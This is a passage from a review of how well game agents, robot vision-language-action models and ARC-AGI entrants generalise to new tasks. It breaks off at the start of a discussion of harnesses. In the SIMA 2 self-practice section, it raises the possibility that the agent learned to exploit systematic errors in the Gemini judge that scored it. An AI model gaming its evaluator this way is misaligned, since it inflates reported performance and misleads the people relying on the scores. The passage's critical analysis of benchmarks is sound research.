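GEA's prompt includes a short description of the game's goal and rules, so a user could in principle describe a game it had never played. Szot and colleagues do not report such a test. They present their main results as generalisation to new tasks, but the labels they give their own benchmarks mostly describe smaller changes:

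| Benchmark | What was new | GEA | Gato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Nothing | 32.7 | 30.9 |
| Procgen | Background | 44.0 | No comparable score |
| Meta-World | Object positions | 94.7 | 87.0 |
| BabyAI | Instructions and grid layout | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| Habitat Pick (a robot picks up objects) | House | 82.5 | Not tested |
| LangR (planning household chores) | Instructions and house | 50.0 | Not tested |

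LangR comes closest to testing new tasks, because some of its instructions require kinds of reasoning absent from the training instructions. GEA succeeded 96% of the time when LangR's instructions involved new objects, but never when they depended on spatial relationships.

GEA compares well with Gato on Meta-World and BabyAI. In Meta-World it used only images, whereas Gato also received readings from the robot arm. In BabyAI it nearly matched Gato after training on about 1% as many demonstrations. Their Atari scores are close but not comparable, because Gato's is relative to specialist agents that often far exceed human players, while the appendix to GEA's paper describes a scale on which 100 is human performance. On the same scale, Gato would probably have scored well above GEA.

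GEA's Atari average also hides many failures on games it was trained on. It scored 0.0 on 23 of the 44 games, and three others, Krull, Robotank and Double Dunk, account for about two thirds of the total. The average fell from 40.3 to 32.7 after reinforcement learning on other tasks, which seems to have caused the drop.

The Procgen results give some idea of what pretraining contributed. Szot and colleagues trained smaller versions of the model with different parts pretrained:

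- with no pretraining, it scored 7.4;
- with only the language part pretrained, 7.6;
- with only the image part pretrained, 24.5;
- with the whole model pretrained, 24.5.

On new levels of familiar games, the benefit thus came from knowing how to interpret images, and knowledge of language added nothing measurable. Training on robots, phones and other domains as well as Procgen raised the score from 23.7 to 24.5, less than the difference one would expect between two runs of the same experiment. These results don't show how GEA would perform on a game it was not trained on.

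### Language-model reasoning at the keyboard

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tests an agent on whole games that were left out of its training. The agent, also called SIMA 2, is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small language model that can process images, trained further to play 3D games. It receives an instruction, such as "chop down the tree", and recent images from the screen, but has no access to the game's internal data. It writes text, which can include reasoning, a reply to the user, and commands for the keyboard and mouse. A program converts the commands into key presses and mouse movements.

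SIMA 2 writes its reasoning and commands in the same sequence of tokens, so its reasoning can change what it does next. When a user asked it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house and walked there. It can also follow instructions in French or emojis, although all its gameplay training was in English.

The training had three parts:

1. People played the games while they or a partner supplied instructions or descriptions. SIMA 2 learned from these recordings by behaviour cloning.
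2. A larger model, Gemini Pro, added reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of good recordings, so that SIMA 2 could learn how words relate to actions.
3. SIMA 2 practised tasks by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks for success.

The agent trained in seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, and three research environments. The first two training stages also included ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's existing abilities, but this worked only partly. The finished agent scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science.

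Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, though it remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. These tests used games, maps and menus from the training data, but started from saved positions that were not in it.

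### ASKA, Minecraft and first-time players

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a survival game about building a Viking village, and Minecraft, a game of mining and building in a world of blocks. SIMA 2 had not been trained on either game, and it was given no examples or further training for the test. It beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each game.

The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 1 managed only two kinds, while SIMA 2 had at least some success on 26. SIMA 2's overall success rate is between about 3.5% and 52%, because it may have completed some kinds of task from only one starting configuration.

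For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who had played other video games but not Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions about the controls and basic rules. On their first attempts, these players succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks. The team suggests that SIMA 2 is approaching the ability of a first-time player, but warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time while SIMA 2 tended to explore badly.

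A more basic limitation is that the comparison stops just as people begin to improve. The researchers used first attempts because people learned a game's rules and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a short memory, and the test did not measure whether it improved from one task to the next, as AdA improved between attempts in XLand.

ASKA seems mainly to have required familiar skills in a new setting. Valheim, one of the training games, is also a Viking survival game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. ASKA has different menus and some different rules, and SIMA 2 at first struggled with its crafting menu. Minecraft looks less like the training games, but mining, crafting and fighting were familiar, and the web has a huge amount of text and video about how to do them in Minecraft. The SIMA Team chose Minecraft partly to see how well SIMA 2 could use what Gemini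 already knew about the game. ASKA is a better test of play in an unseen game because it became available only in June 2024, so Gemini probably knew less about it.

Two informal trials tested SIMA 2 in worlds less like its training games. In The Gunk, the player cleans up a planet with a suction device, which none of the training games have. SIMA 2 completed the first 15 to 20 minutes and learned to use the device by holding down a mouse button. This is the clearest example of a new skill, though a person told SIMA 2 what to do at each stage and the button instruction appeared on the screen. In the other trial, SIMA 2 found its way to named objects in realistic scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. The scenery was very different, but the main skill was still navigation.

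It is also unclear how much training on some games helped SIMA 2 play the held-out ones. SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its base model, data and training method, so the improvement could have several causes. The untuned Gemini scores come from the training environments. Testing the same untuned model on ASKA would show how much the gameplay training helped there, and training SIMA 2 on Valheim alone would show whether the other games helped.

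### Learning a new game by practice

The SIMA Team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The team fine-tuned SIMA 2 on its scored attempts and had it try again.

In the first experiment, which used a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in ASKA. It learned, for example, to find a rain collector and put out a campfire.

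By then, SIMA 2 had trained on these tasks, so its high scores do not show that it could handle other tasks in ASKA. The same kind of Gemini judge supplied both the training signal and the final scores. If the judge made systematic errors, SIMA 2 could have learned to exploit them, raising its scores without a matching improvement in play.

A second experiment provides better evidence. Gemini chose the practice tasks and focused on skills that SIMA 2 lacked, including using ASKA's crafting menu. A person then guided the improved agent through the game, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. The agent did acquire new skills, but the SIMA Team describes its progress in rounds of training, so it is hard to say how much practice that took.

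A third experiment tested whether practice in some worlds helped in others. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3 and then attempted tasks in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on most of the new tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. The scenes and objects were unfamiliar, but both sets of tasks mainly involved finding something and going to it.

### NitroGen and a thousand games

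In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) tried to get transfer from a much larger number of games. They collected videos in which players display their gamepad on the screen, then trained a separate network to read the button presses and joystick movements. This gave them 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games. They hid the gamepad in each video so that NitroGen could not copy the inputs shown on it.

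NitroGen is trained by behaviour cloning. It predicts the next 16 actions from a single image, with no language model and no instruction, so it can play only when the screen makes the task clear. The same image may also call for different buttons, because some players in the training videos had changed their controls.

The researchers first trained NitroGen on the whole dataset and tested it on 30 tasks from ten games. Without fine-tuning, it completed some tasks in many of the games, and it did about equally well on fixed and randomly generated levels. Magne and colleagues take this as evidence that it can adapt to unseen scenarios. But they had not held out any game from training, so the randomly generated levels may have been new levels of games it had already trained on.

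The NitroGen paper tested transfer on two games, a 3D action role-playing game and a dungeon game viewed from above at an angle. For each game, the model was pretrained without it, then fine-tuned on it. The comparison was the same network trained from scratch on the same game data with the same amount of computation, a baseline the Atari study lacked. Pretraining improved the completion rate by 10% on average, and by up to 52% on one type of task with only 30 hours of data from the new game.

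These are relative gains. If the network trained from scratch completed 30% of the tasks, a 10% improvement would raise that to 33%, and a 52% improvement would raise it to about 46%. The average gain is modest for a model trained on more than 1,000 other games. Action role-playing games made up 34.9% of the training hours, more than any other genre, so at least one of the held-out games probably had movement and combat similar to those in the training games.

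The table sets the results on trained and held-out games side by side. The scores use different scales, so they cannot rank the agents:

| Agent | Trained games | Held-out games | Help with the held-out games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 126% of human score | Better than CQL from scratch on five games | About nine hours of recorded play per game |
| GEA | 32.7 on Atari, 44.0 on new Procgen levels | No test | None |
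| SIMA 2 | Close to experienced players | Over 10 points above SIMA 1 on two games | None before practice |
| NitroGen | Some success on tasks from ten games | 10% average relative gain over scratch on two games | Fine-tuning, with 30 hours of play in the low-data test |

Other recent agents are even harder to compare. The SIMA Team lists Lumine and Game-TARS, both from 2025, among the systems that use one agent for many skills and games. According to *GTAGym* (2026), Lumine plays open-world games with a keyboard and mouse, and its developers rely on human judges to score its tasks. *GTAGym* uses the internal state of Grand Theft Auto V to check whether an agent has completed a task, which removes human judges as a source of disagreement.

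*GameWorld* (2026) is a wider common test, with 170 tasks in 34 games and automatic checks of the game's state. It pauses each game while the model chooses an action, so a slow model can still score well. SIMA 2, by contrast, had to act quickly, so its developers used the smaller Gemini model. The games in a common test may not be new to every model, since a language model may have been trained on guides to many of them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* regards ARC-AGI-3, whose games come with no written instructions, as a more direct test of learning unfamiliar rules.

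## Robot models on new objects, new homes and new tasks

NitroGen's developers found 40,000 hours of gameplay in online videos. Robot data is much scarcer, because each recording needs a robot running in real time and often a person to steer it. A model that needed only a few demonstrations of each new task would save a lot of work. Developers have tried to build one by training on many robot tasks and, more recently, by adding knowledge from the web.

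### RoboCat and its goal images

*RoboCat* describes a robot model that DeepMind presented in 2023. The model has Gato's basic design and the same number of weights, 1.18 billion, but it trained only on handling objects with robot arms. At every timestep, RoboCat receives a goal image showing an example of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl. When Gato controlled a real arm, its input had no way to indicate that the goal had changed.

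Goal images also let RoboCat learn from failed attempts. If a robot tries to stack a red block on a blue one but drops it to the side, the recording still shows how to reach the scene in its last frame, so RoboCat can train on the recording with that frame as the goal.

RoboCat trained on 240 tasks, where each combination of arm, skill, set of objects and arrangement of colours counts as a separate task. Of these, 162 are stacking tasks, and 92 of those involve stacking a red block on a blue one with the same type of real arm but different sets of blocks. Under the stricter definition in the first section, many of the 240 would count as variations on a single task.

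The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of RoboCat on 13 further tasks, all with real robots:

| New task | Variations | Success with 500 demonstrations | Success with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit into a bowl | 3 | 84% | 84% |
| Take fruit out of a bowl | 3 | 64% | 72% |
| Fit wooden shapes into matching holes | 3 | 6% | 13% |
| Take the wooden shapes out | 3 | 70% | 82% |
| Lift a gear with an unfamiliar arm and a three-fingered hand | 1 | 56% | 86% |

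The average success rate over the 13 tasks is 56% with 500 demonstrations and 65% with 1,000. RoboCat had already learned to lift the same kinds of fruit and to fit gears onto pegs, which it did 77% of the time on the real arm. The gear-fitting skill did not transfer well to the wooden shapes, which the robot often has to turn before they fit.

These RoboCat scores are more trustworthy than Gato's fine-tuning scores, which came from the best-scoring stretch of testing. RoboCat's developers also used test attempts to choose the best checkpoint, but they then measured that checkpoint again on 100 new attempts.

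### What RoboCat gained from other tasks

For comparison, the researchers tried 59 networks pretrained on images and fine-tuned the best two on the same demonstrations. Both did very poorly on the new tasks, even with 1,000 demonstrations. Neither had any earlier robot training, so this comparison, like the one with Gato's from-scratch baseline, shows that such training helps but not whether its breadth does.

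A second model, RoboCat-lim, trained only on building structures such as stacks and pyramids, so comparing it with the full RoboCat is a better test of whether broad training helps. The full RoboCat did better on the tasks they shared and adapted better to new insertion and removal tasks. Gato's broad training, by contrast, had made it worse at adapting to unfamiliar blocks in simulation. RoboCat also had an advantage on the fruit-and-bowl tasks, but its additional data included lifting fruit, so that advantage may have come from closely related practice rather than from breadth.

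RoboCat-lim was also tested on Gato's hardest task, stacking a blue block on a green one with a real arm. It never succeeded zero-shot, but it reached 82% success after 100 human demonstrations and 88% after 500. Gato had reached 60% with the same 500 demonstrations and some simulated ones. The comparison slightly favours RoboCat-lim, because Gato had not trained with that set of blocks. In simulation, RoboCat-lim could stack blue on green zero-shot with one type of arm but not another, so a goal image was sometimes enough to convey a new goal.

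### Adding new skills to the generalist

Fine-tuning produces a specialist that may lose its old skills. RoboCat's developers therefore used the specialists to produce data for a new generalist:

1. People steer a robot through the new task to record demonstrations.
2. The developers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on them.
3. The copy practises on real robots, while another network judges whether each attempt succeeded.
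4. The developers add the demonstrations and the practice to the old data and train a new generalist on all of it.

Some tasks can reset the table for others, so the robots need less human help between attempts. For example, taking a gear off its peg prepares the table for putting it back on.

A generalist with 364 million weights did better on all four tasks compared when it was trained on the practice data as well as 500 demonstrations per task, rather than on the demonstrations alone. The tasks were lifting each of three kinds of fruit and stacking a blue object on a green one.

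The researchers completed one round of this process. It adds skills with few resources, but the added tasks then count as tasks the model was trained for. The generalist may also perform a skill less well than the model fine-tuned for it. The final RoboCat stacked blue on green 45% of the time, about half the rate of the fine-tuned RoboCat-lim. On most of the added tasks, though, it matched or beat the copies that had produced its data.

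### From web pages to motor commands

A user can ask RoboCat to move an apple only by giving it a picture of the apple in the right place. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), by contrast, start from a network already trained on images and text from the web. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example, and the title of its paper claims that such models "transfer web knowledge to robotic control".

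The transfer is possible because a transformer can process words, images and actions in one sequence. Suppose a robot's demonstrations include bowls but no colanders. The network may have learned what a colander looks like from captioned photographs, and it has learned how to grip something bowl-shaped from the demonstrations. It can then use both when instructed to pick up the colander.

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that controls two-armed robots on wheels. About 400 hours of its training data show such robots doing household chores. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other types of robot, captioned images and questions about pictures.

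The model, also called π0.5, chooses what to do and how to move in separate steps:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

Here o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the user's instruction, ℓ̂ is a shorter instruction that the model generates, and a is a short sequence of movements. If the user asks for the dishes to go in the sink, π0.5 might first generate "pick up the plate" and then the movements for that step. The movements depend on the user's instruction only through the shorter one. Web data can therefore help the model choose the next step, even though the data contains no motor commands.

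Black and colleagues retrained the model without each data source in turn to see what that source contributed. Removing the data from other robots made the model substantially worse at chores. Removing web data did not significantly change the average score on chores, but the model got worse at picking up kinds of object absent from the robot data and, in a separate test, at choosing the next step. Web knowledge alone was not enough, since having GPT-4 choose the steps without any robot training gave worse results than any other method they tried.

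### New homes and familiar chores

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The tasks were to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten attempts at each. The score was roughly the proportion of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The tasks often took two to five minutes, and Black and colleagues report that the robots succeeded consistently.

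The researchers also measured how the number of training homes affected performance. They trained versions of the model on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Each version was trained on the same number of distinct examples, so the household data varied in variety but not in amount. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

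They also trained a version on data from the test rooms. It did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations, so with that many locations, an unfamiliar room hurt the robot's performance little or not at all. Two more versions, one of them trained on data from the test rooms, skipped the earlier training on other data, and both did much worse. The earlier training on a broad mixture of data therefore helped more than data from the test rooms did.

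This is good evidence that π0.5 can work in new places, but its training data included similar cleaning and tidying. In a new home, mostly the objects and scenes were new, which is the second kind of novelty listed in the first section. Physical Intelligence describes the advance as generalisation to new environments and calls the model far from perfect.

In the test with unfamiliar objects, the robot had to pick up a named object from a kitchen counter, and some of the objects belonged to categories absent from the robot data. Performance on these objects also improved with more training locations, but more slowly than on familiar categories. The task was still to pick up an object and put it away.

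π0.5 sometimes failed in places that required new movements. It had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard to open, and it could fail to open a drawer even when it had correctly identified that as the next step.

### An air fryer with no demonstrations

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claimed that the company's latest model, π0.7, could perform tasks absent from its training data, not just work in new places. It also reported the first signs of the model combining skills in new ways. These results come from the company's own tests. The technical paper, *π0.7* by Ai, Amin and colleagues, acknowledges that earlier VLAs often struggled even with instructions they had trained on, unless developers fine-tuned them for the task.

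π0.7 has about 5 billion weights, and its prompt can contain much more than an instruction. During training, labels tell the model how long each recording took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. The model can then learn from poor attempts without copying their faults, because at test time the user asks for fast, high-quality work. Lee and colleagues' Atari transformer used a similar method. The prompt can also include a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, which a separate image model generates. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits this training recipe, and not the network's architecture, for the results.

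The company's main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, for which it collected no demonstrations. The results depended on how much help the robot had:

- With only the instruction to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts and completed part of the task.
- With a person telling it what to do at each step, it did much better.
- After several coached attempts, the company fine-tuned the part of the system that chooses the next step. The robot could then do the task without a coach.

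The coached robot had no example to copy and its weights did not change, but the person coaching it did the planning. The robot still had to connect each instruction to the right object and movement, which does test whether it can combine familiar skills. The fine-tuned version is also impressive, because nobody had to steer the arms to teach it. By then, however, the part of the system that plans had been trained on the air fryer task.

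It was not entirely new before that either. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer or moving its basket, as well as related recordings in a public dataset. The company says these look quite different from what the robot did in the test, and that the model probably also drew on web data. The search took a lot of work because the dataset is so large. Robot developers are beginning to have the same problem as language model developers, who cannot easily tell what their models were not trained on.

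In another test, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. It had trained on folding with a smaller robot, but on no laundry with these arms. It matched the success rate of experienced human operators who were also folding with the industrial arms for the first time. The model transferred a trained task to a new body, whose different size required different movements. The human operators might have improved quickly with practice, as SIMA 2's human competitors did in Minecraft.

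π0.7 also matched or beat specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. Its training included recordings from those specialists, so this is a distillation result like Gato's, though a more successful one. Developers may still need to fine-tune these models for their own purposes. Physical Intelligence offers its latest models through a service that lets customers upload data and do so.

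### Moving the salad dressing

Many VLA developers report scores on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the usual test repeats the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and goals, and moves the objects by amounts too small to notice.

They made larger changes and tested three models: OpenVLA, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and π0.5. The exact scores varied by model and by group of tasks, but the pattern was clear:

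| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| None, apart from tiny shifts in position | Above 90% |
| Objects start elsewhere | Near zero, except that π0.5 kept 38% on one group of tasks |
| A different goal, built from familiar parts | Near zero |
| Objects have another colour, texture or size | Smaller and less consistent drops |
| The instruction has the same meaning in other words | Smaller and less consistent drops |

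OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator, although a new position only creates a new instance of the task and should be the easiest kind of novelty to handle. The arm went to where the object had been in training. π0.5 coped with shifts of up to about 0.4 units, so it was apparently using the image to some extent.

Other changes made the memorised movements easier to see. One task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the robot closed its gripper on empty air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot moved almost exactly as before. This last result is hard to judge on its own, since no action is correct for a meaningless instruction, but together the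 results suggest that the scene was triggering a stored movement.

It also changes how to read the smaller drops. Rewording an instruction won't lower the score of a model that ignores it, so a stable score can be a sign of memorisation. Zhou and colleagues argue this in their results, although their introduction describes the models as severely sensitive to rewording. Whichever description fits a given model, a high score after rewording is not by itself evidence that the model understood the instruction.

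LIBERO's training data makes this failure likely. If the bottle is in nearly the same place in every demonstration, a network that locates the bottle and reaches for it predicts almost the same actions as one that repeats the average demonstrated path. Behaviour cloning then has no basis for favouring the first network. The specialist drones in the first section failed in much the same way.

The collapse is consistent with π0.5's success in new homes because the two versions were trained on different data. The version tested on LIBERO was trained for that benchmark, where positions barely change, while the household version learned from about 100 homes with objects in many different places. A VLA can learn to look for objects, but it can also score high on the standard LIBERO test without learning to do so.

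Zhou and colleagues also found that a model could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. π0.7's coached air-fryer test gives more encouraging evidence on whether models can combine skills, but the coach had already divided the task into steps.

Other researchers have begun to use the altered benchmark. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports 200 attempts for each combination of task group and type of change, then averages the scores for changes to objects, positions, wording and goals. The separate scores matter more than this average, which could hide total failure when positions and goals change.

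### Practising many tasks at once

All these models learned mainly from demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues asked whether practising many tasks also improves a robot model on tasks it has not practised. They started from π0.5 and used a simulated benchmark, MolmoSpaces, in which a robot must pick up one of 18 kinds of object in various household scenes. Before practice, π0.5 succeeded about 30% of the time on the training tasks.

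They compared three methods of learning from practice:

- **Imitating successes.** The model makes many attempts and then trains on the successful ones.
- **Choosing with a critic.** A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow an action. π0.5's weights stay fixed. It proposes 32 possible actions, and the robot carries out the one that the critic rates highest.
- **Training with a critic.** The critic's ratings also change π0.5's weights, so that it produces highly rated actions more often.

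The number of training tasks ranged from one to 144, each with one object in one scene. After practising a single task, the model got worse at picking up other objects. With more tasks, both methods that used a critic began to help on tasks outside the training set. The best gains over the original π0.5 were 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and 39 points for new objects. Imitating successful attempts gave much weaker results.

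As with Xia and colleagues' language-model agents, judging actions seems to have carried over to new tasks more easily than producing them. Korniak and colleagues' critic also takes π0.5's internal representation of the scene and instruction as input, so some of the critic's ability to handle new objects may come from π0.5's earlier training.

The robot's performance depended on which tasks it practised as well as how many. Practising with one object in up to 16 scenes helped in new scenes but hardly at all with new objects. Practising with eight objects, each in a single scene, helped with both. A new scene mainly changes what the robot sees, but a new object often needs a different grip. The robot apparently has to practise different grips to get better at new ones.

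The gains also depended on how closely the new objects resembled those used in practice. Practice with spatulas helped the robot pick up forks and knives, which need a similar movement. The researchers increased the training set from 64 tasks to 144, adding bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. This raised the success rate on wine bottles from 24% to 44% when the critic only chose among actions. When the critic's ratings also changed π0.5's weights, success on wine bottles stayed at 12% or below, worse than before any practice. Changing the weights gave the best results overall, but it could damage skills that the practice did not cover.

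In this study, "unseen" means only that a task was absent from the practice stage, and π0.5's earlier training may have included similar objects. The goal was always to pick something up, so the results cover new objects and scenes, some of which required new movements, but not new kinds of task.

Korniak and colleagues used LIBERO to test a robot model on something closer to new kinds of task. The robot practised up to 64 tasks and then attempted others, many with completely different scenes, movements and goals. Practice did not improve performance on the unseen tasks. Imitating successes made the model substantially worse at them, while choosing with a critic did little damage.

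A better method or a set of more than 64 tasks might produce more transfer than the LIBERO experiment did. The researchers did not test training with a critic, the method that had worked best in MolmoSpaces. Choosing with a critic barely improved performance even on the 64 practised tasks, so there was little improvement to transfer. But the gains in MolmoSpaces came from practising the same basic skill on similar objects, so they are not evidence that practice on loosely related tasks would teach a robot a wholly new one.

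## ARC-AGI: a test in which every task is new

Training on up to 64 LIBERO tasks did not make Korniak and colleagues' robot model better at the others. In that study, as in most of the earlier ones, the people who trained the model also chose which tasks to hold out. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet, then at Google, introduced in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates these roles. One group writes puzzles and keeps some of them secret, and other people train models however they like and submit them. A nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, now runs the test and its successors under the name ARC-AGI.

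### Buying skill

Chollet argues that a high score on a task is weak evidence that a system is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could have learned many other things too. A chess program may not be able to learn anything else. Its developers can give it almost any level of skill at chess with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge.

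Intelligence tests written for people do not solve this problem. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in such tests. Chollet argues that in cases like this, the developer solves the abstract problem and then writes the solution as code.

He therefore wants test tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system, and calls success on them developer-aware generalisation. Most of the held-out tasks in earlier sections do not meet this standard. For example, Wei and colleagues kept inference datasets out of FLAN's instruction tuning, but they knew when they designed the training that inference would be the test. Chollet also rejects large collections of known tasks as tests of generality, because developers can prepare for each task.

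His formula expresses intelligence as a ratio, averaged over a chosen range of tasks. For each task, the numerator is how far the system had to generalise to reach a given level of skill, and the denominator is its experience plus its priors, meaning the relevant knowledge it started with. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a simpler version, which divides the speed of learning a skill by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

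Suppose a task requires 100 units of generalisation, and two systems each start with 20 units of relevant knowledge. One reaches the required skill after 30 units of experience and scores 100 / (20 + 30) = 2. The other needs 380 units of experience and scores 100 / (20 + 380) = 0.25, though it performs the task equally well. A third system, whose developers programmed in the whole solution, has nothing left to generalise and scores zero.

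The units in this example are invented. Chollet defines the real ones with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general procedure can compute that length, so the formula is more useful for guiding test design than for scoring an actual model.

### Objections to the definition

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) supports this doubt by pointing out that a deployed system that no longer learns has zero efficiency at acquiring new structure over that period, but not zero intelligence. Chollet could answer that he is rating the capacity to learn, which a person keeps even when not using it. That answer is weaker for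 a network with frozen weights, unless in-context adaptation counts as learning.

Another complaint is that the definition leaves out resources such as energy and time. *A Matter of Time* (2026) observes that an AI system can gain skill on a fixed benchmark without having to construct the tasks or keep itself alive, as an animal must. It proposes dividing the gain in competence by the combined data, energy, development and time used, then multiplying by a measure of the system's continued viability. Chollet's paper already covers some of this in a section on computation, time, energy and risk. Viability also seems more relevant to whether something is an organism than to whether it is intelligent.

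*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the approach ties general intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies to the test rather than the definition, which does not mention puzzles. It is still the most important of these objections for interpreting ARC scores, because a model can get better at one class of puzzle without getting better at learning in general.

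### Working a grid puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the input into the output, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new input. In this invented example, letters stand for colours and dots for empty squares:

```
Pair 1            Pair 2            Test
R . B    B . B    R . B    R . R    Y . G
. B . →  . B .    . B . →  . R .    . G . →  ?
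B . .    B . .    . R R    . R R    Y Y .
```

In both pairs, every coloured square takes the most common colour. The test grid has three yellow squares and two green ones, so the answer is the same arrangement in yellow. The first pair would also fit a rule that turns red to blue, but in the second pair blue turns red. A rule that gives every square the colour of the top left one fits the second pair but not the first.

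Neither yellow nor green appeared in the examples, so a solver that had stored a table of colour changes would fail. The examples also do not prove the majority rule, because copying the colour of the bottom row fits both pairs and gives the same answer here. A person prefers the majority rule because counting is a familiar idea. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge that ARC requires to priors like this, close to what people are born with, so that knowing a language or a school subject would give no advantage.

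By the definitions in the first section, two ARC puzzles with different rules are closer to separate tasks than to instances of one task, even though they share a format. For five years, most approaches could not handle the changing rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that scores on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20% until 2024. That year's competition drew more than 1,430 teams, and the winner scored 55.5%. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids, but its puzzles combine several rules.

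### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games and gives no examples or instructions. The agent sees a picture of the game and the level number. A language model receives the picture as text. The agent has to try actions, notice what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019.

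A preview of ARC-AGI-3 came out in July 2025. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes its six games, each with eight to ten levels and new mechanics at every level. Agents were ranked by the number of levels they completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. In the final evaluation, an agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, which left plenty of room for fairly systematic trial and error.

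The full version, released in March 2026, penalizes wasted actions much more heavily. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions people needed by the number the agent needed, squares the result, and caps it. If people needed 20 actions, an agent that took 40 gets 25% for the level, and one that took 200 gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent failed or that it succeeded with far more actions than people needed. Action counts are the closest ARC-AGI has come to measuring the experience term in Chollet's formula, at least for experience of the game itself.

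The scores rose quickly on both of the newer tests. All of these come from ARC Prize:

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
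| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure reflects a rescoring in April and was the best of any model in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The ARC-AGI-3 scores are for the Semi-Private set. ARC Prize does not publish the games in this set, but it has to send them to developers' servers to test their models.

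In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2's unfamiliar grids but 7.8% on unfamiliar games. These two scores are the hardest to reconcile with the view that ARC-AGI-2 measures general learning ability. Either the model's skill with grids did not carry over to a new format, or something about the games test lowered its score.

### What the model may remember

OpenAI argued for the second explanation. To play a game, a language model needs a harness, a program that passes it each observation, carries out its actions, and controls how much of the history h from the first section the model can still see.

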